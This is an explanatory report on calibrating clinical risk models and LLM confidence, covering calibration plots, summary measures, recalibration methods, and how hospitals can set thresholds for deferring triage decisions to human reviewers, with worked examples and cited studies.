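The AUC can't show whether a model's probabilities are right, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but even women who almost certainly had cancer would then fall below the threshold for the more extensive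 operation.

A model can rank patients by risk slightly better than another and still overestimate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while the NICE Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. With the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206, almost twice as many.

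The same paper distinguishes four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall outcome rate. Weak calibration also requires that predicted risks not be, on average, too extreme or too close to the overall rate. Moderate calibration is the level defined above. Strong calibration requires the right risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which no real model achieves. A vendor who reports that predicted and actual admissions matched over a year has shown only mean calibration.

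### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot has the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the outcome on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, all the points fall on the diagonal. The 1,000 patients in the example would appear as a point at 5% across and 8% up, which is above the diagonal because the model underestimates their risk. Points fall below the diagonal when the model overestimates risk.

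A calibration curve often starts above the diagonal on the left and ends below it on the right. This means the model's low predicted risks are too low and its high ones too high, usually because of overfitting.

The analyst can draw the plot by sorting patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or by fitting a smooth curve. Equal groups can mislead in triage because most patients have a very low risk. The top tenth might include everyone with a predicted risk from 10% to 90%, so the plot would show the patients who matter most as a single point. A smooth curve avoids this but is reliable only if there are enough high-risk patients.

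In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues suggested a minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. A hospital needs about 4,000 visits to reach that minimum if 5% of visitors deteriorate, and about 10,000 if 2% do.

### What each summary number misses

Researchers often replace the plot with a single number. The invented results below cover 10,000 visits, including the same 1,000 patients, and show what each number leaves out.

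| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected to deteriorate | Deteriorated | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 80 | 1% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 8% |
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 180 | 22.5% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 390 | 390 | 3.9% |

The model ranks patients well, with an AUC of about 0.83, but some of its probabilities are badly wrong. It underestimates the risk for patients it puts at 5%. Patients it puts at 50% have an actual risk of 25%, so the hospital might hold intensive care beds for people who don't need them.

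The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of patients who had the outcome by the sum of the predicted risks:

$$\text{O:E} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i \hat p_i}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk overall. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Here the ratio is 390/390, a perfect 1, because the two errors cancel out.

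The calibration slope measures whether the risks are too spread out. The analyst converts each predicted risk to log odds, $\text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a straight line to the outcomes:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\hat p)$$

The calibration slope, *β*, should be 1. A value below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme. The slope for the table is about 0.87, which suggests a problem but doesn't show where it is. The slope also misses errors that affect everyone equally. For example, a model that doubled every patient's odds would still have a slope of exactly 1. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of the 40 papers they checked had interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. Analysts should report it with the calibration intercept, which is the value of *α* when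 *β* is fixed at 1 and which detects a general shift. Even when the slope and intercept are both ideal, the calibration curve can bend away from the diagonal.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted risk and what happened, counting the outcome as 1 and its absence as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and on average no set of probabilities can score better than the true ones. But the score mixes calibration with ranking, and it depends on how common the outcome is. The model in the table scores 0.0344, not much better than the 0.0375 that would result from giving all 10,000 patients a risk of 3.9%. Replacing each predicted risk with the rate observed in its group would improve the model's score only to 0.0330. A serious calibration error in a small group hardly affects the score.

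The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the gap between the average prediction $\bar p_b$ and the observed rate $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of patients in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b\rvert$$

With the four rows as bins, the ECE is 0.010, an average error of one percentage point, and the 8,000 low-risk patients dominate that average. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the analyst merges the top three rows into one, expected and observed cases are both 310 and the ECE falls to zero.

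A model's predictions can also be right on average but wrong for a subgroup. Suppose 10,000 patients have a predicted risk of 5% and 500 of them deteriorate. If 1,000 of them use insulin and 90 of those deteriorate, the true risk is 9% for insulin users and 4.6% for the other 9,000. Sax and colleagues found undertriage among patients who use insulin, so a hospital should check this group. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, guidance published in the BMJ, recommends reporting the slope, the intercept and the ratio with confidence intervals, ideally for key subgroups as well as overall. Ashour and colleagues could not pool calibration results from triage research because studies reported them too inconsistently.

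### Repairing the probabilities

A hospital can often correct a model's bad probabilities without retraining it. To make the correction, the hospital needs data on past patients, preferably its own, whose outcomes are known and who were not in the training data. It then needs data on a separate set of patients to check the correction.

The smallest correction changes only the intercept, which moves every patient's log odds by the same amount. Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, estimates both *α* and *β* from the equation above and uses the line to convert old risks into new ones. Because it estimates only two numbers, it can work with a few hundred patients if enough of them had the outcome. It can only correct errors that follow a straight line on the log-odds scale. In the table, it would change 50% to about 42% and 5% to about 5.4%, but the observed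 rates were 25% and 8%. The 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5% would still fall below the 6% threshold.

Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with the series of steps that best fits the outcomes, requiring only that the corrected risk never falls as the original risk rises. For the table, it would return the observed rates of 1%, 8%, 22.5% and 25%, which is the right correction. It needs a lot of data because each step is little more than a raw frequency. With 200 patients in the top row, the true risk behind the observed 25% could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 31%. With 20 patients, it could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, and the corrected risk might then be less accurate than the original. Isotonic regression therefore suits hospitals with thousands of usable records, including many patients at high risk.

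Temperature scaling has a single parameter, *T*. For a yes-or-no outcome, it divides the log odds by *T*, so a *T* above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%. It needs the least data of the three, but it can't correct a model that overestimates every risk, and it leaves a predicted risk of 50% unchanged. It makes more sense for a model that chooses among several options, such as five acuity levels, where it can reduce excessive confidence in the top choice without changing that choice.

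None of these methods makes a model better at ranking patients by risk. Platt and temperature scaling leave the ranking unchanged, and isotonic regression can only add ties. Recalibration may even worsen some familiar measures, such as accuracy. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX in their 2024 paper, its calibration plot moved closer to the diagonal and its Brier score improved. At the usual 10% threshold, however, it caught more cancers but also flagged more benign tumours, and overall accuracy fell. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the recalibrated model, even though doctors chose the 10% threshold because they consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary operation.

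### Moving the model to another hospital

A model can be well calibrated at one hospital and poorly calibrated at another only because fewer patients deteriorate there. Suppose that 5% of patients deteriorate at the first hospital and 2% at the second, but the two hospitals have the same mix of symptoms and vital signs among patients who deteriorate, and the same mix among those who don't.

Take 1,000 patients at the first hospital with a predicted risk of 20%, of whom 200 deteriorate and 800 don't. In an equally large intake at the second hospital, patients who deteriorate are only two-fifths as common, so 80 of them have this combination of findings. Patients who don't deteriorate are slightly more common, 98% of the total instead of 95%, which makes about 825. The true risk is therefore 80 out of 905, or 8.8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

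$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.02/0.98}{0.05/0.95} \approx 0.097, \qquad p' \approx 8.8\%$$

The same calculation turns a predicted 6% into 2.4%. If the second hospital kept the 6% rule, it would escalate patients at well under half the true risk the first hospital intended, and false alarms would take up its senior doctors' time. To escalate at a true risk of 6%, it would need a threshold of about 14% on the uncorrected score. The AUC would be the same at both hospitals, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

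When only the outcome rate differs, changing the intercept fully corrects the model's probabilities. Usually other things differ too, such as how sick a patient must be to get an intensive care bed. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues described a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients at 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease. At a hospital in Innsbruck, 44% of patients had it. Correcting for the outcome rate alone would have raised every predicted risk, but the model was already overestimating risk in Innsbruck, presumably because the patients there scored higher on its risk factors. Its calibration slope was also only 0.63. Re-estimating the model's coefficients from 4,888 local patients fixed the problem. A hospital should therefore make its own calibration plot before it corrects a model, and make another later, because outcome rates also change over time.

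### Getting a confidence figure from an LLM

Calibration applies to a model's confidence in its recommendations as well as to predicted risk. Of the recommendations made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. A conventional risk model outputs a probability, but an LLM outputs text, so getting a probability from it takes an extra step. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts the methods for doing this into three kinds.

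The simplest is to ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any LLM and costs almost nothing.

Another way to estimate the model's confidence is to read the token probabilities. An LLM produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single digit for the acuity level, the probability of the token "2" can serve as the confidence in level 2. This works less well for an answer in sentences, because the probability shrinks with every added word and reflects the choice of wording. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities.

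The last method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If 17 of 20 answers are level 2, the confidence in level 2 is 85%. This multiplies the computing required, and it measures whether the answers are consistent, not whether they are right. The models that kept picking the wrong letter in Fraile Navarro's asthma test could easily have appeared confident by this measure.

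Studies disagree about which method of measuring a model's confidence is best. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs from 2024 or earlier on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 whether the answer was right or wrong. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. Token probability still needed calibrating. The best cut-off for GPT-4o rounded to 100%, and answers above it were right 98% of the time, compared with 66% for answers below it.

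*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found the opposite order when LLMs marked students' work. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. The task, the models and the measure all differed, so neither result is a safe guide to triage. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), token probabilities become less reliable after a model is trained on human preferences, and *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen the calibration of stated confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that one signal can be well calibrated in a model while another is not. A vendor who reports that an LLM is "calibrated" should therefore specify which signal was tested, and the hospital should use that one.

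Newer models are better at stating their confidence, but the improvement is uneven. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 2,000 medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060, and GPT-4o was the worst, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 answered more questions correctly than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but was more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. The average ECE across models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that spread is chance, because each specialty had only 100 questions, but a threefold difference is still a good reason not to apply one overall figure to every specialty.

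Exam questions also contain all the information needed for the answer, which real patients' records often don't. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two older open models the vital signs and blood results of 660 hospital patients and asked for the probability of sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. This tested predicted risk rather than confidence. Both stated and token probabilities ranked patients no better than chance on average. The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models gave every patient practically the same risk. Yet for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional model trained on the hospital's data, even though the conventional model ranked patients better on all three diagnoses.

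### A model built to return probabilities

Another option is a model that outputs probabilities directly. Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe, takes a list of possible actions and returns a probability for each. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares Jev with four general-purpose LLMs prompted to state their probabilities. The paper reports no external funding and no relationship between its authors and TypeSafe.

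The main test used 135 decision points from 62 reconstructed cases in CARE-Bench, a public set of tests for models that advise patients. At each point, the model chose between asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. Jev chose correctly 53.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Jev had the best Brier score, 0.610 (lower is better). This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all four actions, so a model that gave each action a 25% probability would score 0.750. Jev's lead over the next model, DeepSeek Flash at 0.630, is small for a test with 62 cases, and You and colleagues did not calculate a confidence interval for it.

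Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.226, meaning that its probability for its top choice differed by about 23 percentage points, on average, from how often that choice was right. DeepSeek's ECE was 0.133. The best ECE in the study, 0.009, came from a baseline that ignored the patient's details. It always gave non-urgent care a probability of 36%, the share of earlier cases for which that was the right answer, and it was right 35.6% of the time. The baseline was nearly perfectly calibrated, but it was no help in triage because it treated every patient the same. On a third measure, which heavily penalizes a model for giving the correct action a very low probability, Jev did slightly worse than this baseline.

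The most worrying result is that Jev rarely asked for missing information. At 37 of the 135 points the right action was to ask a question first, and Jev did so at three of them, compared with ten for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that rarely asks could easily give a low risk to a patient whose blood pressure nobody had taken. When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it flagged 36 of the 37 points as needing more, but also 53 or 54 of the other 98, depending on the format of the question. Rewording the question changed its decision at 15 to 17 of the 135 points.

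Jev did better when judging whether someone needed emergency care in 453 health conversations from HealthBench, another public test. Its Brier score was 0.299 and its ECE 0.081, compared with 0.306 and 0.069 for GPT-5.6 Sol. You et al. switched off or minimised the general models' reasoning to keep them fast, and did not recalibrate any of the five. Both tests compared the models' answers with reference answers rather than patient outcomes, and neither involved a hospital queue.

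### Recalibrating an LLM's stated confidence

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated an LLM and reports its calibration before and after. ConfTriage sorts lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan, into probably benign and probably malignant. It doesn't decide which hospital patients are seen first, but its method could be used for that.

The researchers used 955 nodules from a public database. A program turned radiologists' ratings of each nodule's shape, edges and texture into a sentence, and an LLM generated a probability of cancer from that sentence. The researchers then corrected that probability with Platt scaling, fitted on data from patients outside the test group. If the corrected probability was between 22% and 78%, the system passed the case to an image-reading model that the same team had built. No case went to a human. The paper includes no statement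 about funding or competing interests.

Platt scaling halved the ECE, from 0.0845 to 0.0421. The share of nodules that the LLM handled without the second model rose from 65.5% to 76.5%. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of cancers it found with the share of its alarms that were right, rose from 0.878 to 0.882. The Brier score barely changed, from 0.1239 to 0.1230, probably because, as in the table of 10,000 visits, most of it came from uncertainty that recalibration cannot remove.

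These figures are probably better than a hospital would get. Islam and colleagues left out nodules that the radiologists had rated as uncertain, for which a confidence figure would be most useful. They also checked the model against radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results. In their data, 55% of the nodules counted as malignant, whereas only a few in a hundred emergency patients become critically ill, so a triage model would need its own scaling parameters.

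Islam and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that calibration makes the handover to the second model nearly optimal. They prove that the system's extra error, compared with an ideal system using the same second model, is at most

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \hat p(x) - \eta(x)\rvert + \pi$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the true probability of cancer for a nodule with findings *x*, and *π* is how often the two systems disagree about which cases to pass on. The first term is the average distance between the model's probability for a nodule and the true one. Nobody can observe that distance, so the paper uses the ECE instead. A low ECE doesn't keep the distance small in general, though the paper argues that it does under mild conditions. For example, a model that gave every nodule a 55% chance of cancer would have an ECE of about zero on these data, but its estimate would be far from the true probability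 for almost every nodule.

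## Setting the point at which a human must decide

If a hospital can trust a model's confidence figures, it can let the model decide the cases it will probably get right and hand the rest to a nurse or doctor. Researchers call this handover "deferral". It happens when the model's confidence is below a set level, called the review threshold.

### The basic rule

The threshold depends on four quantities: the model's confidence *c*, the harm *H* from a wrong allocation, the burden *R* of one human review, and the share *h* of cases the human gets wrong. *R* includes staff time and the patient's extra wait.

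If the model decides, the expected harm is (1 − *c*)*H*. If a human decides, the hospital pays *R* and still expects harm of *hH*. It should therefore defer when

$$(1-c)H > R + hH, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c < 1 - h - \frac{R}{H}$$

Suppose reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, and one wrong allocation counts as much as 100 reviews. Then *h* is 0.05, *R*/*H* is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.94. Of 100 cases with a confidence of 0.90, the model would get ten wrong. Reviewers would get five wrong, and the 100 reviews would count as one more error, making six in total, so review is better. At a confidence of 0.96, the model would get four wrong, which is fewer than six, so the hospital should let it decide.

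The threshold falls as reviewers become less accurate. In the study by Moon and colleagues, experts disagreed with nurses on 14.7% of records, which would put the threshold at about 0.84. With the 32.2% mistriage rate that Sax and colleagues found, it would be about 0.67. A hospital must measure *c* and *h* against the same standard. If "correct" means the level the nurse chose, the nurse is always correct by definition, so the comparison is meaningless.

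The rule also depends on three assumptions that may not hold: that the model's confidence is calibrated, that human and machine errors do equal harm, and that people do no worse on hard cases than on easy ones.

### When the confidence is too high

Suppose 6,000 cases pass the 0.94 threshold with a mean confidence of 0.97. The hospital would expect 180 errors, but if the model is right on only 93% of these cases, there will be 420.

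Reviewing all 6,000 cases would have been a burden equivalent to 360 errors, or 0.06 per case. The hospital thought automation was better than full review by the equivalent of 180 errors, but the extra errors made it worse by 60, which changes the decision. A check on past patients, split by confidence, could show which confidence levels account for the difference. The last column of this invented check is in the same units as the errors.

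| Stated confidence | Patients | Errors expected | Errors found | Cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 3,000 | 45 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.94 to under 0.98 | 3,000 | 135 | 300 | 180 |
| All | 6,000 | 180 | 420 | 360 |

The model is overconfident in both rows, but automation is still worthwhile in the first. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would reduce the total cost to 300, with 120 from errors and 180 from review. Recalibrating the model would be better, but a higher threshold is a reasonable stopgap until then.

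### When people and machines fail differently

A machine that assigns a patient the wrong triage level may do more harm than a nurse who makes the same error, because the nurse has seen the patient and may later notice that they look worse. If machine errors are twice as harmful, the hospital should defer whenever 2(1 − *c*) exceeds 0.06, which raises the threshold from 0.94 to 0.97.

Human error on hard cases, by contrast, lowers the threshold. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 5% of all cases but on 20% of those where the model's confidence is below 0.90. The threshold for these harder cases is then 0.79. At a confidence of 0.85, the expected loss is 0.15 if the model decides and 0.21 if the reviewer does, so a review makes things worse on average.

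Rather than accept a model that is wrong 15% of the time, the hospital may need a different reviewer. A senior doctor who costs three times as much but gets only 8% of these cases wrong would bring the cost down to 0.11.

### Undertriage and overtriage need separate thresholds

A single confidence figure doesn't tell staff which way the model is likely to be wrong. Let $p_u$ be the probability that its recommendation is not urgent enough and $p_o$ the probability that it is too urgent, with harms $H_u$ and $H_o$. The human reviewer has corresponding error rates $h_u$ and $h_o$. The hospital should defer when

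$$p_uH_u + p_oH_o > R + h_uH_u + h_oH_o$$

Suppose one undertriage is as bad as 20 overtriages or 100 reviews, and reviewers undertriage 2% of patients and overtriage 10%. If an undertriage counts as 1, the expected loss from sending a patient to review is 0.01 for the review itself, 0.02 for undertriage and 0.005 for overtriage, or 0.035 in total. If the AI's only possible error is undertriage, the hospital should defer to a reviewer once the probability of that error passes 3.5%. The threshold rises to 70% if the only possible error is overtriage.

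Suppose the model recommends level 3 for the breathless woman with diabetes with 90% confidence and assigns the other 10% to level 2. Her expected harm is 0.10, so a nurse should decide. For the man with the twisted ankle, it recommends level 4 with 55% confidence and assigns the other 45% to level 5. His expected harm is 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.023, so the model can place him. A single confidence threshold of 0.80 would wrongly have let the model place the woman and sent the man to a nurse.

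*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built such unequal harms into a model that predicts a patient's acuity level from vital signs and the main complaint. The model was trained and tested on two sets of emergency records, the larger with 418,100 visits. On that set, increasing the penalty for undertriage relative to overtriage changed the results as follows.

| Penalty ratio | Undertriage | Overtriage |
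|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Going from 1 to 3 added fewer than one overtriage for each undertriage avoided, while going from 3 to 5 added about two. Qiang and colleagues chose 3 as a practical compromise between the error rates. Nobody had measured how much harm each kind of error did.

### The curve of error against share automated

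Selective prediction means letting a model answer only the cases it is confident about. To see what this achieves, a hospital ranks past patients by the model's confidence and plots the error rate among the cases it answers against the share it answers, called coverage. The error rate should fall as coverage falls.

In the second set of records that Qiang and colleagues used, the model was wrong on about 27.5% of patients when it decided every case, and on 17.1% when it decided only the 80% it was most confident about. Undertriage fell from 11.2% to 5.3%. Per 1,000 patients, the 200 deferred cases contained about 138 of the 275 errors, but about one in six of the remaining decisions was still wrong. With the penalties in the basic rule, a hospital would automate far less than 80% of cases. The test counted the triage level on file as correct, so some of these errors may be the nurse's rather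 than the model's.

Achieving high accuracy can require giving up nearly all of the automation. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a model that assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways, as part of getting treatment approved in advance.

| Confidence threshold | Share automated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
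| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 98.6% accuracy for this system, even though it would leave more than 99% of the work to staff. An accuracy figure for a system that defers cases to staff is uninformative without the share of cases it decides itself.

Raising the threshold can lower the model's accuracy on the cases it still decides. Doku proves that this never happens if, and only if, the model is no more accurate on the cases in each band just below a possible threshold than on all the cases above it. A hospital can easily check this condition on past patients. In Doku's hospital data, accuracy rose through all five confidence bands, from 23.1% to 93.9%. If the model were instead more accurate in a middle band than on the cases above it, raising the threshold past that band would hand clinicians some of the cases the model decides best.

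The curve can also look good while the model still misses many abnormal cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model that looked for abnormalities in images of the digestive tract. When the model kept only its most confident quarter of cases, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from normal images, where specificity rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. Sensitivity among the cases it kept was only 61.1%, so it still called about two in five of the abnormal ones normal. Healthy people are often the easiest to be confident about, and the same is likely in triage.

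*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) likewise found that common summary measures can hide failures of selective prediction. A better curve for triage would show the number of missed critical illnesses per 1,000 patients on the vertical axis. *CURA* (2026), which uses clinical text to predict risks such as death, plots missed events in this way. It also counts how often the model confidently labels a high-risk patient as safe.

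### Learning when the human is better

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the human is. Suppose the model is right for 90% of patients with leg pain and nurses are right for 97%. For frail patients with vague weakness, the model is right 85% of the time and nurses 80%. A threshold of 0.88 would send only the frail patients to the nurses, so the less accurate decision-maker would handle each group.

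Learning to defer fixes this by estimating both error rates for each type of case. Madras and colleagues presented the idea in 2018, according to Doku, as a way to make the human and the model together more accurate and fairer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to learn the prediction and the decision to defer jointly. The method needs past cases for which the model's output, the human's decision and the right answer are all known. Ordinary triage records contain the human's decision, and running the model on them supplies its output, but the right answer is harder to obtain.

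The best-known medical example is CoDoC, an imaging tool that Google and DeepMind researchers developed with outside partners. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), and Nature Medicine published the final version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It takes the model's score for an image and uses past cases with similar scores to estimate whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right.

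Those estimates are noisy because disease is rare. The researchers tuned CoDoC for British breast screening on 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. With so few cancers, many cut-offs fit the past data equally well but perform differently on new patients. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which usually leaves one clear range of scores in which to defer to a clinician.

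The test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. Britain's usual practice, in which two readers assess each case and a third gives an opinion if necessary, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. CoDoC, deferring to that process, had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, and reduced readers' work by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded specificities imply about 20%.

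In tests with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have brought a significant improvement. A hospital should therefore check whether a model's confidence score helps identify the cases where its staff do better than the model before it buys software that acts on that score. All of these results come from readings that clinicians had already made, and clinicians who receive only the difficult cases may read them differently.

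*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a newer system for the eye disease glaucoma that decides whether to defer an image and also which of 12 experts should get it, given who is available. On 899 test images, the model alone was right 75.5% of the time. Deferring 43.7% of the images raised accuracy to 96.0%. But only 336 of the images came with ophthalmologists' own diagnoses. Zhan had to construct expert opinions for at least some of the others, so the gain with real experts is uncertain.

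### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. The model's answer can stand if the set contains one acuity level, but a human decides if it contains several. *I don't know* (Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich, 2025) applied the method to 560,486 adult emergency visits to predict at triage where each patient would go next.

The usual method needs a group of past patients who were not in the training data.

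1. For each patient, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct level from 1. A high score means that the correct level surprised the model.
2. Choose a tolerated miss rate *α*, such as 10%. Sort the *n* scores from low to high and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 999 patients this is the 900th.
3. For a new patient, include every level whose score is no higher than that one. If the 900th score was 0.70, the set includes every level with a probability of at least 30%.

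If new patients come from the same population as the past ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct level on average. The method is appealing because this holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a bad model produces larger sets.

The guarantee does not account for harm. With the probabilities used earlier, the breathless woman's set contains only level 3, because level 2 has a probability of just 10%, so the software would place her without review. The set for the man with the ankle injury contains levels 4 and 5, so he would go to a nurse. The rule that weighed the two harms sent her to a nurse and placed him without review.

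The 90% guarantee also sets no separate limit on errors among the patients whom nobody reviews. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have two-level sets that always contain the true level, and the other 500 have one-level sets, which the system acts on automatically, and 100 of those are wrong. Overall, 90% of the sets contain the true level, but one in five automatic decisions is wrong. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* therefore calls for two guarantees: a limit on errors among the patients the system acts on, and a separate one that the sets for deferred patients contain the true answer often enough.

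Rare illness makes the problem worse. If a share *π* of patients become critically ill, the usual guarantee ensures only that the sets include critical illness for at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

of those patients. In a lung cancer group where 22.8% died within two years, this came to 56%, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, calculate. In an emergency department where 5% become critically ill, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no protection at all. The method may be wrong about 100 patients in 1,000, and all 50 critically ill patients could be among them.

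Li and colleagues saw something similar when they applied a model trained on other patients to 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. At first the system sent everyone for review. After a simple correction for the lower death rate in this group, it sent only 42.5%, and overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But it cleared 39% of the patients who later died, which a hospital monitoring only coverage and workload would have missed. The correction made almost no difference with a second model, so the harm depends on the model.

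The natural remedy is to set a separate cut-off for patients who have the outcome. This reduced the share of patients who died that the system had cleared to 1.7%, but it sent 95.6% of all patients for review. The study had too few deaths to do better. A 10% miss rate requires at least nine past patients with the outcome, and the calibration groups averaged about seven. With fewer than nine, the method always includes the outcome as a possibility, so it can't clear anyone. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99. A department where 5% of patients become critically ill would need about 2,000 past patients to expect that many, and more for a stable cut-off.

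Large prediction sets are a problem even where there is enough data. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reported coverage close to 90%, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible answers, so they were correct only because they ruled nothing out.

The guarantee also fails when the patients change. When *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a skin-lesion model on an outside set of images, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2%. A stricter rule partly compensated by letting the model decide only 11.5% of cases instead of 32.4%, but accuracy on those cases still fell from 97.9% to 93.0%.

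### When there aren't enough reviewers

A threshold of 0.94 might defer 90 of the 300 patients who arrive in a day, when staff can review only 40. Reviewing the 40 with the lowest confidence can waste the reviewers' time, because a nurse may be little more accurate than the model on those patients. Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right about one patient and a nurse is 65% likely, while for another patient the figures are 80% and 95%. If errors would be equally harmful for both, the nurse should see the second patient, where review prevents three times as many errors on average.

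Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best rule in general is to give the human the cases where the human's advantage is largest, up to the limit of capacity. Limited capacity has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to *R* for every review. If human accuracy is the same on every case, the hospital can raise *R*/*H* until the rule defers exactly 40 patients. If *R*/*H* has to reach 0.12, the threshold drops from 0.94 to 0.83.

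The 50 patients who no longer get a review are worse off, and the hospital should know by how much before it accepts the system. The theory treats capacity as a long-run average, but an average of 40 reviews a day is little help on a Saturday night when 30 cases need review within the hour. The paper's practical algorithm raises the threshold for sending cases to a reviewer who has had more than their share, which spreads the work but doesn't add staff.

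Deferring more cases to human reviewers eventually adds little accuracy. When Zhan capped deferral at 25% of images, the system deferred 20.1% and was right 89.7% of the time. With a cap of 40%, it deferred 34.2% and was right 94.2% of the time. Without a cap, it deferred half of the images and was right 94.6% of the time. A hospital can plot accuracy against deferral rate from its own records to decide how many reviewers it needs.

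The hospital must also decide what happens when no clinician is free. Zhan's system keeps the model's answer, which may be tolerable for a slow disease such as glaucoma. In an emergency department, the patients the model is least certain about would then get an unreviewed decision just when the department is busiest. A safer default is to give the patient the most urgent level that is still plausible until a clinician can review the case.

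### Where published thresholds come from

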